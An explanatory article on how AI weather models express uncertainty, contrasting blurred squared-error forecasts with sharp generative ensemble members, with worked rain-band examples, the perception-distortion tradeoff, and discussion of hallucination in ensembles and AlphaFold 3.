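# Realistic AI-Generated Images and the Hidden Uncertainty of Scientific Forecasts

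## What is an AI weather forecast, and how can it express doubt?

A weather forecast estimates the future temperature, pressure, wind, humidity and rain at each point of a grid. Traditional forecasts come from computer models that solve the equations of physics. An AI weather forecast comes from a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Since 2025 the main European and American forecast centres have run such networks every day alongside their physics-based models.

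Some of these networks produce maps as detailed as a satellite or radar image. But a forecast also needs to state how likely the mapped outcome is, and the detail doesn't show that. A map can show every band of rain in a storm a week ahead, although the storm may well pass somewhere else. The flood scenes and forecast maps that general image generators now produce also show detail without showing how likely the outcome is.

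### From observations to a forecast

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere at once, so forecast centres combine readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and the resulting estimate the analysis, according to *From observations to forecasts* (2026) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

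The model then steps forward in time. It computes the weather a little later, takes that result as its new starting point, and repeats. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into three-dimensional blocks and solves the equations for each. A neural network skips the equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write its step as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

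where x(t) is the state of the global atmosphere at time t, NN is the network, and Δt is often between 6 and 24 hours. With 12-hour steps, a 15-day forecast takes thirty passes through the network.

The analysis is always slightly wrong, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors grow from step to step. After about two weeks, most of the information in the starting state is gone, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which introduces an experimental AI system for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The errors grow faster on some days than on others. In its history of thirty years of ensemble forecasting, ECMWF says that some early forecasts stayed accurate far into the future while others went badly wrong within a day or two. AI has not removed the problem, and Scott (2026), in *AI is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, a meteorologist's account for The Weather Network, expects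 forecasts always to involve words such as "chance" and "probability".

### Ensembles, members, mean and spread

A single forecast doesn't show whether today's errors will grow quickly or slowly. Forecast centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time and place that "start from slightly different initial conditions" (ECMWF, *TIGGE at 20*, 2026). Each forecast is called a member. The ensemble mean is the average of all members, and the spread is how much the members differ, which forecasters measure as the standard deviation about the mean.

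The forecast probability of an event is the share of ensemble members that predict it. If 20 of 50 members predict more than 25 mm of rain in a town in a day, the probability is 40%. ECMWF publishes charts of this quantity. Such a forecast is trustworthy only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.

When ECMWF began operational forecasting in 1979, it issued single forecasts, and its researchers tried various ways to predict how good each one would be. They concluded that only ensembles could do this. ECMWF's first operational ensemble, in December 1992, had 33 members on a grid of about 210 km and ran three times a week. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction began running ensembles operationally around the same time. Today ECMWF's physics-based ensemble uses a 9 km grid.

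Ensembles of neural networks need more than small changes to their starting conditions to represent uncertainty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared how quickly forecasts diverge as the initial differences between them shrink. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In both deterministic and generative neural networks, tiny differences grew slowly, and at the same rate whatever their size. Larger initial differences grew in much the same way in physics-based models and neural networks.

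The researchers trace the slow growth to training data that omit small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei Cloud, fits that explanation. In its version with 1-hour steps, growth was nearly as rapid as in a physics-based model, but the forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps. So the missing butterfly effect seems to be part of the reason these models forecast well. It also means that if the members of an AI ensemble differed only by tiny changes at the start, their forecasts would be too similar, so developers have had to find other ways to vary them.

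### Physics-based, deterministic and generative models

A deterministic model always produces the same single forecast from the same starting data. Physics-based models are deterministic in their basic form, and so were the first neural weather models to draw wide attention. *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026) credits Pangu-Weather as the first AI model to surpass the accuracy of traditional numerical prediction. Pangu-Weather appeared in 2023, and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed the same year.

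A generative model draws samples from a learned distribution, so each run can give a different, detailed outcome. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), does this by diffusion. It starts with random noise in place of the weather map for 12 hours ahead, then refines the noise step by step into a state that fits the current and previous weather. Repeating the process with new noise gives another member of the ensemble, the set of forecasts. A 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on one specialised chip, and the ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks).

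ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, is a generative model that produces forecasts without diffusion's long refinement. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, engineers inject random noise into the network during training, and the network learns to turn the noise into the range of weather that could occur. New noise at forecast time then produces new ensemble members.

The leading AI systems in operation at the end of 2026 mix these designs.

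| System | Operator | How it makes forecasts | Members | Operational since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | Deterministic network | 1 | February 2025 |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | Generative network | 51 | July 2025 |
| AIGFS | NOAA | Deterministic network | 1 | December 2025 |
| AIGEFS | NOAA | Networks with varied starting states and weights | 31 | December 2025 |
| HGEFS | NOAA | AIGEFS joined to a physics-based ensemble | 62 | December 2025 |
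| WeatherNext 3 | Google | Generative network | 64 | 2026 |

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent of the National Weather Service, made AIGFS by retraining GraphCast partly on its own data (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). An ensemble does not require a generative model. For AIGEFS, NOAA's developers take the varied starting states of their physics-based ensemble and add variety by using different sets of network weights saved during training.

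On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both of its AI systems to a second version and announced that it had stopped running outside developers' AI models in real time (ECMWF, 2026). WeatherNext 3 starts a new 15-day ensemble every hour (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026).

Physics-based models are still used alongside all of these. AIFS ENS takes its starting state from physics-based data assimilation, and when the AI ensemble went live, ECMWF (2025) called its physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for high-resolution fields. In November 2026 the National Weather Service began operational use of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a new physics-based model for North America.

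### Blur and spread

The two kinds of neural network express doubt in different places. *Measuring Sharpness of AI-Generated Meteorological Imagery* (Ebert-Uphoff, Ver Hoef and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GREMLIN, a deterministic network that uses satellite images to estimate what weather radar would show in places without radar, such as mountains and open ocean. Its output is visibly blurrier than a real radar image because the input leaves several rain patterns possible, and the network returns roughly their average. The more those patterns differ, the smoother the average, so greater doubt appears as more blur. The next section explains how training leads to an average in one kind of network and to detail in the other.

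A generative model returns one of the weather patterns that its input allows. Each picture is sharp no matter how many other patterns were possible, so the uncertainty is visible only in the differences between several pictures generated from the same input.

Forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan on 12 October 2019, show that a sample map can be sharp even when the forecast is very uncertain. Price and colleagues used GenCast to forecast the typhoon one day and 15 days ahead. One day ahead, the sample maps of humidity were sharp and nearly identical. Fifteen days ahead, they were still sharp and had as much fine detail as the reconstruction of the actual weather, by a measure of how much a map varies at each scale. The mean of 50 samples was somewhat blurry at one day and much blurrier at 15. GraphCast's single forecast blurred in the same way. The typhoon's predicted tracks covered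 a wide range seven days before landfall and a small one by the last day.

Someone who saw a single GenCast map would therefore have had no visual clue to whether it was a one-day or a 15-day forecast. GraphCast's map would have given a rough clue, because it had lost detail. GenCast can represent doubt only across its samples, so publishing one sharp map hides that doubt. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues also warn that the chosen sample might be an outlier. They recommend producing an ensemble and checking its spread. Where the spread is small, a single member is enough. Where it is large, the publisher can mark the doubtful regions or show several members.

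Neural networks trained to minimise average squared error tend to produce blurry forecasts, though a deterministic model need not. A single physics-based forecast is detailed but shows only one possible outcome, so long before AI, forecasters faced the problem that one sharp map can hide uncertainty.

Developers can also reduce the blur in a deterministic network's forecasts without giving it any spread. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced an upgrade of AIGFS that replaced the squared-error measure used in training, partly to reduce "the so-called blurring issue" at longer lead times. The upgrade improved forecasts of rain and hurricane strength. But blur is the only sign of uncertainty in a single AIGFS map, so the more the upgrade removes it, the more users have to rely on AIGEFS or HGEFS to see how uncertain a forecast is.

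### Forecast fields and rendered scenes

Realistic weather pictures from AI come from two different processes. In one, a model uses the state of the atmosphere to compute a forecast field, which is a grid of physical quantities such as rain in millimetres per hour. Software then colours the grid, and the result can look just like an observation. WeatherNext 3 also predicts the readings of weather satellites, in 11 channels of infrared and visible light, so its output includes what amounts to a satellite picture of a future moment. GREMLIN's synthetic radar is another picture of this kind, although it estimates the present.

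General image generators produce rendered scenes or graphics, usually from a written request. The result may be a photograph-like view of a flooded street or a picture in the style of a forecast map. Kitsios (2025), in *AI weather models can now beat the best traditional forecasts*, notes that GenCast is a diffusion model much like these generators, but that its input is the current state of the atmosphere instead of text.

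That difference in input determines whether the pictures can be used to estimate uncertainty. Meteorologists can compare a forecast field with what happened, point by point, and can run the model fifty times to count how often the storm hits the coast. An image generator can also produce fifty pictures of flooded streets, but they vary with its training pictures and the wording of the request. Counting them gives no probability of a flood unless someone ties the request to a forecast.

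### A rain band with two possible paths

An invented example shows precisely how blur differs from spread. A narrow band of rain is approaching and will bring 10 mm/h to exactly one of two places, A or B, with a 50% chance of each. The table shows three forecasts of this event, assuming the generative model has learned the chances correctly.

| Forecast | What the picture looks like | Rain at A | Rain at B |
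|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred forecast | One wide, pale area of rain over A and B | 5 mm/h | 5 mm/h |
| One sharp member | One narrow, dark band over A; B is dry | 10 mm/h | 0 mm/h |
| Ten members | Ten maps, each with one narrow, dark band: five over A, five over B | 10 mm/h in five, 0 in five | 0 mm/h in five, 10 in five |

The blurred forecast shows an outcome that cannot occur. It is also ambiguous, because a day when both places were certain to get a steady 5 mm/h would produce the same map. The ten members distinguish the two cases. Their mean at A is also 5 mm/h, but every member differs from it by 5 mm/h, so the spread is 5 mm/h. If steady rain were certain, the spread would be zero.

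Suppose the local authority issues a warning when rain exceeds 8 mm/h. It would warn nobody if it used the blurred map, although one of the two places is certain to exceed the limit. If it used the single member, it would warn only A, which is wrong half the time. The ten members give each place a 50% chance and also show that exactly one will need help, so the authority could keep one pump crew ready between the two. A map with "50%" printed on A and on B would not show that only one place will be hit. Averages mislead about wind for a similar reason. If a westerly and an easterly gale are equally likely, the average wind is calm, and Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecast wind speeds were too low.

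Ten members are still a small sample. If an event has a 50 percent chance, even a perfect model's ten members would split five and five only about one time in four, and seven to three or wider about a third of the time. The typical error in the estimated chance is about 16 percentage points with ten members and 7 with fifty.

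## Why do generative models draw detail that the data cannot settle?

The blurred map and the sharp map of the rain band can come from two networks trained in different ways on the same weather records. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by returning the average of all the outcomes its input allows, and the average of many detailed maps is smooth. A generative network has to return one of those outcomes, so where the input doesn't determine the small features, it fills them in at random to resemble past weather.

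### How squared error produces an average

Developers train a deterministic network by giving it a past state of the atmosphere and having it forecast the next one. At every grid point, they square the difference between the forecast and what happened. They then adjust the network's weights to reduce the average of these squares, the mean squared error, and repeat this over decades of weather data.

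The archive contains many situations that look nearly alike to the network but developed differently afterwards. The network can give only one answer for all of them. Let X be the rain that actually falls at some point, m its average over all the outcomes that can follow a given input, and c the network's answer. Then

E(X − c)² = E(X − m)² + (m − c)²,

where E means the average over those outcomes. (The cross term vanishes because X − m averages to zero.) The first term on the right stays the same whatever the network answers. The second is smallest when c = m. So the best possible answer is m, which statisticians call the conditional mean: the average outcome, given the input.

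Averaging over the possible outcomes removes detail that the input doesn't determine. A large low-pressure system is fairly predictable for several days, so it is in almost the same place in every possible outcome and still appears in the average. A shower is in a different place in each outcome, so it becomes a faint smear.

In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) calculated how much smoothing minimizes a forecast's expected squared error. If a feature's natural variations have a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of it has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth, the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ. This is lowest when σ = ρ, so at a correlation of 0.6 the network minimizes its error by forecasting variations only 60% as large as the real ones.

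The same thing happened in a real model, a version of GraphCast. During training, the strength of its forecast temperature waves about 400 km long stayed close to their correlation with the truth. In the full-resolution model's five-day forecasts, waves about 1,250 km long had lost a quarter of their energy, although the model's grid points are less than 30 km apart.

### How a diffusion model draws one sample

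In *Score-based diffusion nowcasting of GOES imagery*, Chase, Haynes and colleagues (2025) train a network to forecast infrared satellite images ten minutes ahead. They add random noise of varying strength to a real image, and the network learns to recover the original. The network also receives the two preceding satellite images as its condition, the information that ties the result to the current weather.

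To make a forecast, the process runs in reverse:

1. The computer fills the grid with random noise strong enough to hide any image.
2. The network takes the noisy grid and the two latest satellite images, and returns its best guess at the clean image.
3. The computer moves the grid a small way towards that guess, which leaves slightly less noise. It may also add back a little fresh noise, so that the samples vary more.
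4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 36 times in this model, until the noise has gone and one sharp image remains.

That image then becomes part of the input for the next ten minutes, and 18 rounds make a three-hour forecast. GenCast follows the same scheme on a global scale, but it turns noise into the change over the next 12 hours and adds that change to the current state.

The network in step 2 also learned by squared error, so its guess is also a conditional mean, and early in the process that guess is blurred. But the final image is sharp because the guess depends on the noisy grid as well as on the weather, and the grid gradually makes one outcome more likely than the others.

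In the rain band example, 10 mm/h of rain will fall at either A or B, with equal chances. Suppose the starting noise has a standard deviation of 80 mm/h and is 113 mm/h higher at A than at B, a typical difference for noise that strong. This difference is very weak evidence of rain at A, so an ideal network guesses 5.4 mm/h at A and 4.6 at B, which is nearly the blurred forecast. The grid moves slightly towards that guess. Suppose that later the noise's standard deviation has fallen to 5 mm/h and the grid is 6 mm/h wetter at A. The ideal guess is then 9.2 mm/h at A and 0.8 at B, and after some further steps all the rain is at A.

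Nothing in the weather data favoured A; the random numbers led the model to put the rain band there. Chase and colleagues explain that if the computer adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise determines the whole path to the final image. The model learns what a rain band looks like from its training archive, but chance determines where this one goes, so another run with new noise may put it at B.

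Diffusion is one way to get such samples. Developers can also train a network to minimize the CRPS, a score for a whole forecast distribution, as ECMWF did for one of its ensemble models.

### What a sharp sample costs in accuracy

The table gives the summed squared error over the two places for four forecasts of the rain band.

| Forecast | Rain falls at A | Rain falls at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
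| Blurred map, 5 mm/h at both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sharp map, 10 mm/h at A | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Sharp map, 10 mm/h at B | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| No rain at all | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The blurred map is off by 5 mm/h at both places whatever happens, so its squared error is always 25 + 25 = 50. A sharp map is either perfect or off by 10 mm/h at both places, which gives an error of 200. Its average error is 100, double that of the blurred map. A model that always drew the band at A would also average 100, so squared error can't distinguish a model that samples the two outcomes fairly from one that always draws the same one.

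The factor of two holds in general. Let S be a sample from a perfect generative model. S then has the same distribution as the real outcome X, given the input, and is independent of it. Write

X − S = (X − m) − (S − m).

Squaring and averaging gives

E(X − S)² = E(X − m)² + E(S − m)² − 2E[(X − m)(S − m)].

The first two terms are equal because X and S have the same distribution, and the last is zero because they are independent. So E(X − S)² = 2E(X − m)², which means the sample has twice the mean squared error of the conditional mean. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved this for whole images in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. The sample's root mean squared error, which forecasters usually quote, is about 41% higher than the conditional mean's.

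Averaging several samples removes most of the extra error of a single sample. The mean of n perfect samples has 1 + 1/n times the minimum error, so in the rain-band example the mean of ten samples has an error of 55 and the mean of fifty has an error of 51. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) describes the same pattern in a generative rain model. Each sample is a plausible future and their mean has a lower error, but the mean tends to underestimate heavy rain.

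Chase and colleagues also got their lowest error from the mean of a ten-member ensemble. Their model learns to correct the forecast of a plain network trained on squared error. Even a single member had a lower error than the plain network. This doesn't contradict the factor of two, which applies to a perfect sampler compared with the true conditional mean. A real network only approximates the conditional mean, and this one fed its own blurred output back into itself 18 times. The single member also seems to have been the best of its ten, which would make its error lower than a typical member's.

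A larger comparison matched the theory more closely. Meignin, Mallet and Viltard (2026), in *Generative and deterministic deep learning models comparison for fine-scale precipitation retrievals*, trained several generative and deterministic models to estimate rain over France from infrared satellite images, with radar as the reference. The deterministic models were more accurate at individual points but systematically underestimated extreme rain. The generative models produced more realistic patterns, including rare heavy rain. All the models mapped rain on a 1 km grid, but the satellite images resolve only about 6 km over France, so the finest detail had to come largely from what the models had learned about rain in general.

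### The double penalty for a misplaced storm

Meteorologists ran into this problem long before neural networks. If a forecast puts the right storm in the wrong place, squared error counts the mistake twice, once for the rain the forecast missed and once for the rain it predicted where none fell. Forecasters call this the double penalty. In the table, the misplaced band has an error of 200, 100 for each half of the mistake, while the map with no rain has an error of 100. By this measure, a forecaster who gets a storm's size and strength right but its position wrong does worse than one who misses the storm completely. As long as the forecast band and the real one don't overlap, a 20 km miss has the same error as a 500 km miss.

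For physics-based models, the double penalty was mainly a problem for scoring, since a finer model has more small features to misplace. When developers train a network with squared error, the penalty affects the forecasts, because the network can avoid it by weakening any feature it can't locate.

Subich and colleagues removed that incentive with a training measure that scores the strength of the variations at each scale separately from how well they line up with the truth. Retraining GraphCast with this measure improved its effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which its maps have realistic variation, from 1,250 km to about 160 km. In five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian, in September 2022, the original and retrained models both placed the hurricane within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Over that summer's tropical cyclones, the two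 models were equally good at position, and the retrained model was better at strength.

The retrained GraphCast is still deterministic, so it returns the same sharp map on every run. Deterministic models can therefore also draw detail that the data can't settle. A user can see which of a generative model's details are guesses by running it again. With a sharpened deterministic model, the user has to vary the starting data, for example by comparing forecasts that began at different times, as Subich and colleagues did to measure the model's spread.

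### What the perception-distortion trade-off proves

Blau and Michaeli proved that accuracy and realism conflict in image restoration, where a program tries to recover an original picture from a noisy or coarse version. A forecast fits the same framework if we treat the current analysis as the coarse picture and the future weather as the original.

Distortion is the average difference between restored pictures and their originals. Perceptual quality is a separate measure of how closely restored pictures, as a group, resemble real pictures as a group. In one test of perceptual quality, an ideal judge sees one picture, equally likely to be real or restored, and has to say which it is. If the two groups match perfectly, the judge is right only half the time.

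The theorem applies whenever the input leaves the original partly undetermined. Each level of distortion limits how realistic the results can be, and requiring less distortion never raises that limit. Under a mild condition, the more accurate the results already are, the more realism must be given up for each further gain in accuracy, and the same holds in reverse. The tradeoff exists for any measure of distortion, so replacing squared error with a better measure can weaken it but not remove it. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs, none had both the best accuracy and the best realism.

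The theorem describes a limit, so a sharper forecast isn't necessarily a less accurate one. A program that is still far from the limit can improve in both realism and accuracy, as the satellite forecasts of Chase and colleagues did. Realism in this sense also doesn't show that any particular picture is accurate. A program that ignored the current weather and returned a random radar image from the archive would pass the judge's test perfectly, but its forecasts would be useless.

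Perfectly realistic results require at most twice the expected squared error of the smoothed forecast, and often less. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) showed that random sampling is often not the most accurate way to get them. For example, if the variations of the single feature with a correlation of 0.6 follow a bell curve, the smoothed forecast has an expected squared error of 0.64 and a random sample has 1.28. Stretching the smoothed forecast's variations back to their natural size gives a result exactly as realistic as the random sample, with an error of only 0.80.

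Stretching looks like the better choice for a single picture. But the stretched forecast is the same every time, so users cannot tell from it that the correlation was 0.6 and not 0.95. A user who needs the odds is better off with the random samples, even though each is further from the truth.

### Detail over the Amazon and the Himalayas

The amount of guesswork in a map's detail varies from place to place. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models*, an ECMWF study by Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues (2025), shows this. Downscaling means adding fine detail to a coarse forecast. In this study, the grid went from about 100 km to about 30 km, so roughly ten fine cells replace each coarse one. According to the researchers, a coarse input has a distribution of possible fine-scale fields rather than a single correct answer.

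A diffusion model was trained on pairs of coarse and fine forecasts for 2003 to 2022. In 40 denoising steps, it generates only the difference between the fine field and a smoothly interpolated version of the coarse one.

Over the Amazon rainforest, the coarse state only weakly determines small-scale winds and temperatures. A deterministic model trained on squared error tends to produce fields there that are too smooth, while the diffusion model generated varied small-scale patterns consistent with the large-scale flow. Over the Himalayas, the large-scale flow and the fixed terrain determine much of the fine structure, such as the pattern of cold and wind around ridges and valleys, and the two models differed little. They still differed little when the researchers removed terrain height from the input, presumably because the model could infer it from other variables such as the temperature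 near the ground.

In the rain band example, with equal chances, the blurred map has an average error of 50 and a sample has 100. If a mountain range makes rain at A 99% likely, the errors drop to about 2 and 4. The sample's error is still twice as large, but both errors are small, and the two models draw practically the same map.

ECMWF's regional comparison consists of maps for one lead time, 24 hours, and the paper doesn't include the deterministic model's maps of the Himalayas, so it illustrates the contrast without measuring it. The generative model is supposed to add detail to the coarse forecast, but in some ensemble members it also moved Hurricane Idalia, which struck Florida in August 2023, and made it stronger. The result still made physical sense, since the lowest pressure stayed at the centre of the winds.

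A single downscaled map does not show which details came from the input. The wind field over the Amazon looks as crisp as the one over the Himalayas. To identify those details, a user has to generate several samples from the same coarse forecast and see where they agree. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent, so the user also has to compare the samples with observations to tell whether a detail is a hallucination, a false feature added by the model.

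### Why a blurred forecast is no honest report of doubt

A blurred map looks uncertain, but it contains no probabilities. As the rain band showed, a squared-error forecast of 5 mm/h can mean steady rain, an even chance of 10 mm/h, or a one-in-ten chance of 50 mm/h. A town's drains may cope with 10 mm/h and fail at 50, and the town can't tell from the forecast which it faces.

Blurring weakens extremes most, because an extreme is usually one unlikely outcome among many milder ones. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (2026) cites Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in November 2023. Leading AI models captured its track and large-scale structure, but their peak winds were 8 to 9 m/s (about 30 km/h) lower than in ECMWF's physics-based model, enough to change a warning. The paper also proves that when the governing equations are nonlinear,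 as the atmosphere's are, the average of several possible futures generally violates them even though each future satisfies them. The blurred map can therefore show a state that the atmosphere could never be in.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers built an artificial system that jumps at random among 100 states and trained two small networks to predict the next state. One returned a single number and learned by squared error, while the other returned a probability for each state. Their root mean squared errors were almost identical, at 0.579 and 0.577. The second network's probabilities were also very close to the true ones, while the first network scored about 800 times worse on that measure. The size of this gap is partly an artefact, because the first network gave no probabilities and the researchers had to assign 100% to the state nearest its answer. The similar errors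 are the more useful finding, because someone who saw only those scores couldn't have told which network had learned the probabilities.

Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues point out that blur reflects both the weather's unpredictability and the network's shortcomings. Consistent with this, Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast learned to smooth the fine scales before it learned to predict them, so some of the blur reflected the network's lack of skill. The spread of a generative model's forecasts also combines these two sources of uncertainty.

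Whether a blurred or a sharp map is more useful depends on the job. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more to someone who wants the chance of rain at one place, and sharpness to someone who wants to know how severe a storm could be, even if its position is off. A set of samples can serve both people. Someone with the ten maps of the rain band can average them into the blurred one or count how many put heavy rain on a given town, but no one can recover the ten maps from the average.

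## When is a realistic detail an error?

Suppose a generative model draws a storm over a town for Thursday, and Thursday turns out dry. If half of the model's maps put the storm elsewhere, the map may have been a fair sample of what could have happened, in which case the model made no mistake. If no storm could have formed there, the storm was an error. The two maps could look equally real, so a viewer has to know what a map represents before judging whether a detail is an error.

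Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a philosophical study of generative AI in science, builds a definition of hallucination on this point. A generative model's output is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

1. It misrepresents its target under the accepted way of reading outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is non-strategic, meaning that nobody introduced it on purpose to simplify a problem.
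3. The misrepresentation comes from the model's generative activity. The model did not inherit it from its training data or its input.

The second condition excludes deliberate simplifications, such as a physicist's frictionless slope. The third excludes forecasts that are wrong because the analysis, the estimate of current weather they start from, misplaced a storm.

Rathkopf explains the first condition with the example of someone learning about cats from real photographs mixed with generated ones from a website. People normally read a photograph as showing a particular animal at a particular place and time, and every generated picture is false when read that way. But a learner who knows which pictures are generated can read them as examples of what cats look like and learn something true from them. On Rathkopf's account the pictures are still misrepresentations, because the accepted reading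 of photographs hasn't changed, but they needn't mislead anyone.

Some machine-learning researchers instead define hallucination relative to the training data. Rathkopf discusses a study by Aithal and colleagues that counts an output as a hallucination if it falls where the real data have very low probability. The network's estimate of the clean image tends to fluctuate more during denoising for such outputs, and the researchers removed 95% of the hallucinations in their test data by discarding the outputs that fluctuated most. This works for artificial data whose true distribution is known. But a record heatwave is also rare in the archive, so the same filter might discard a correct forecast of one. It might also keep a forecast of an ordinary-looking storm on a day when no storm could form.

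### Why better training may not eliminate hallucinations

Rathkopf gives two arguments that any generative model with complex outputs will sometimes hallucinate. One is that no archive contains enough information to determine which outputs are genuine possibilities. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible protein sequences of 100 amino acids, and the number of possible weather maps is also astronomical. A useful model has to produce cases that aren't in its archive, and some of them will be wrong.

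The other argument is geometric. Realistic examples occupy thin regions in the space of possible outputs, with gaps between them. In the rain band example, the realistic maps form two groups, one with the band over A and one with it over B. A neural network tends to learn a smooth approximation of the data, which leaves some probability in the gap between the groups. A sample from the gap might show rain over both A and B, just as early image generators drew hands with six fingers. Generative models also learn local patterns more easily than long-range ones, so every part of a weather map can look right while the whole map violates a conservation law.

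These are good reasons to expect hallucinations, but they aren't proofs, and they don't establish an error rate. A model could in principle make too few to matter. Rathkopf doesn't conclude that scientists should avoid generative models. Scientists can discard bad outputs before using them, or attach a warning that changes how people interpret them.

### Members that were never meant to come true

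*Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEEDS, a Google Research model that generates large ensembles with little computation. Forecast centres can usually run only 10 to 50 members with a physics-based model, because each one needs a full simulation. SEEDS takes two members of the 31-member US physics-based ensemble and typically generates 512 new ones, on a coarse grid of about 2 degrees (roughly 220 km).

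Forecasters read each ensemble member as one way the weather might turn out, so a member isn't false just because it shows a storm that never arrives. According to Rathkopf, a member misrepresents the weather if it shows something that isn't a genuine possibility, by which he means something inconsistent with the physics of weather.

Physical consistency seems too weak a test. A map of a January cold spell is consistent with physics, but it wouldn't belong in an ensemble forecast made on 7 July for the following week. Each member must also be able to follow from the current weather, which is much harder to check.

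Seven days before a heatwave reached Lisbon in July 2022, none of the 31 members of a physics-based ensemble forecast was as warm near the ground as the air turned out to be. Li and colleagues estimated from that ensemble that the event had a less than 1% chance of happening. SEEDS started from two of those members, and the 16,384 members it generated covered the event much better. A forecaster looking at its hottest members a week ahead could reasonably have suspected hallucinations, since the physics-based model had produced nothing like them, yet heat that extreme was possible. But one heatwave can't show that SEEDS gave it the right probability, because a model that scattered its members far too widely would also have covered it.

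Li and colleagues also compared the spread of the generated ensembles with that of the full US ensemble. For forecasts between four and ten days ahead, the generated spread matched the full ensemble's pattern better than either the spread of the two starting members or the typical spread for the time of year. So SEEDS adds information about uncertainty that the two starting members lack. But the researchers acknowledge that their checks can't rule out hallucinations in individual members.

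Rathkopf argues that bad ensemble members do little harm as long as they are rare and don't all err in the same way, because each is a tiny part of the ensemble. This holds for common events. Five bad members out of 512 can change a probability by at most about one percentage point, which hardly matters for a 40% chance of rain. But an event with a 1% chance should appear in only about five members, so five bad members that all show it would roughly double the estimated risk. A few bad members therefore distort forecasts of rare events most, and Li and colleagues present rare events as a main reason for building large ensembles.

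### One member published as "the forecast"

Suppose a website takes one of the ten rain band maps, with the band over A, and publishes it as "Thursday's rain". The numbers in the grid are the same, but readers now take the map as a statement of where rain will fall instead of one possible outcome. Half the time the rain falls at B, and that statement is false.

The false map may not be a hallucination in Rathkopf's sense. The model's generative activity played a part, since the random noise put the band over A. But the map was a fair sample until the publisher dropped the other nine and changed the label. It seems more accurate to call this the publisher's error, because a better model wouldn't prevent it, while labeling the map "one of ten equally likely outcomes" would.

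### Maps that are false under any reading

A map that shows something physically impossible is wrong, however it is labelled. For example, a neural network can forecast negative rain unless its developers prevent it. Ben-Bouallègue notes in *What is a realistic forecast?* (2026), an ECMWF paper on how to judge AI forecasts, that developers can build the network so that it never produces negative values, or set such values to zero afterwards.

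Other impossibilities are harder to see. Rathkopf's example is hydrostatic balance, the near-equality between the upward push of air pressure and the downward pull of gravity. The weight of the air in a layer fixes how much the pressure drops from its bottom to its top. Warm air weighs less than cold air, so a warm layer has to be thicker to produce the same drop. The textbook formula is

thickness = (RT/g) ln(p₁/p₂),

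where T is the layer's average temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant for air, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top. Between 1,000 and 500 hPa, a layer that averages 0°C is about 5,540 m thick, and one that averages −10°C is about 5,330 m thick.

A generated member could combine the colder air with the thicker layer. The temperature and height maps would each look normal, and only someone who compared them would find the fault. With SEEDS even that check is approximate, because the model forecasts temperature at only two levels. Rathkopf adds that there are too many possible inconsistencies of this kind to build a test for each.

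### Protein structure where none exists

AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules. Biologists normally read its output as a molecule's actual shape, whereas forecasters read an ensemble member as one possibility among many. An invented feature is therefore false to biologists, even if the model also produced other versions of the shape.

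Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no stable shape. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model may invent plausible-looking structure there. As with a sampled rain map, the fine detail is sharp even where the network is uncertain. AlphaFold 2, which is not a diffusion model, typically drew disordered regions as loose ribbons, so biologists could see that the prediction was uncertain. AlphaFold 3 doesn't always draw them that way, and *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a guide from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), warns that the invented regions may appear as helices, a common form of real protein structure.

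The developers reduced the problem by adding structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data, because that model represented disordered regions as long, open loops. AlphaFold 3 also generates several candidate structures and ranks them, penalizing overlapping atoms and favoring loosely packed shapes.

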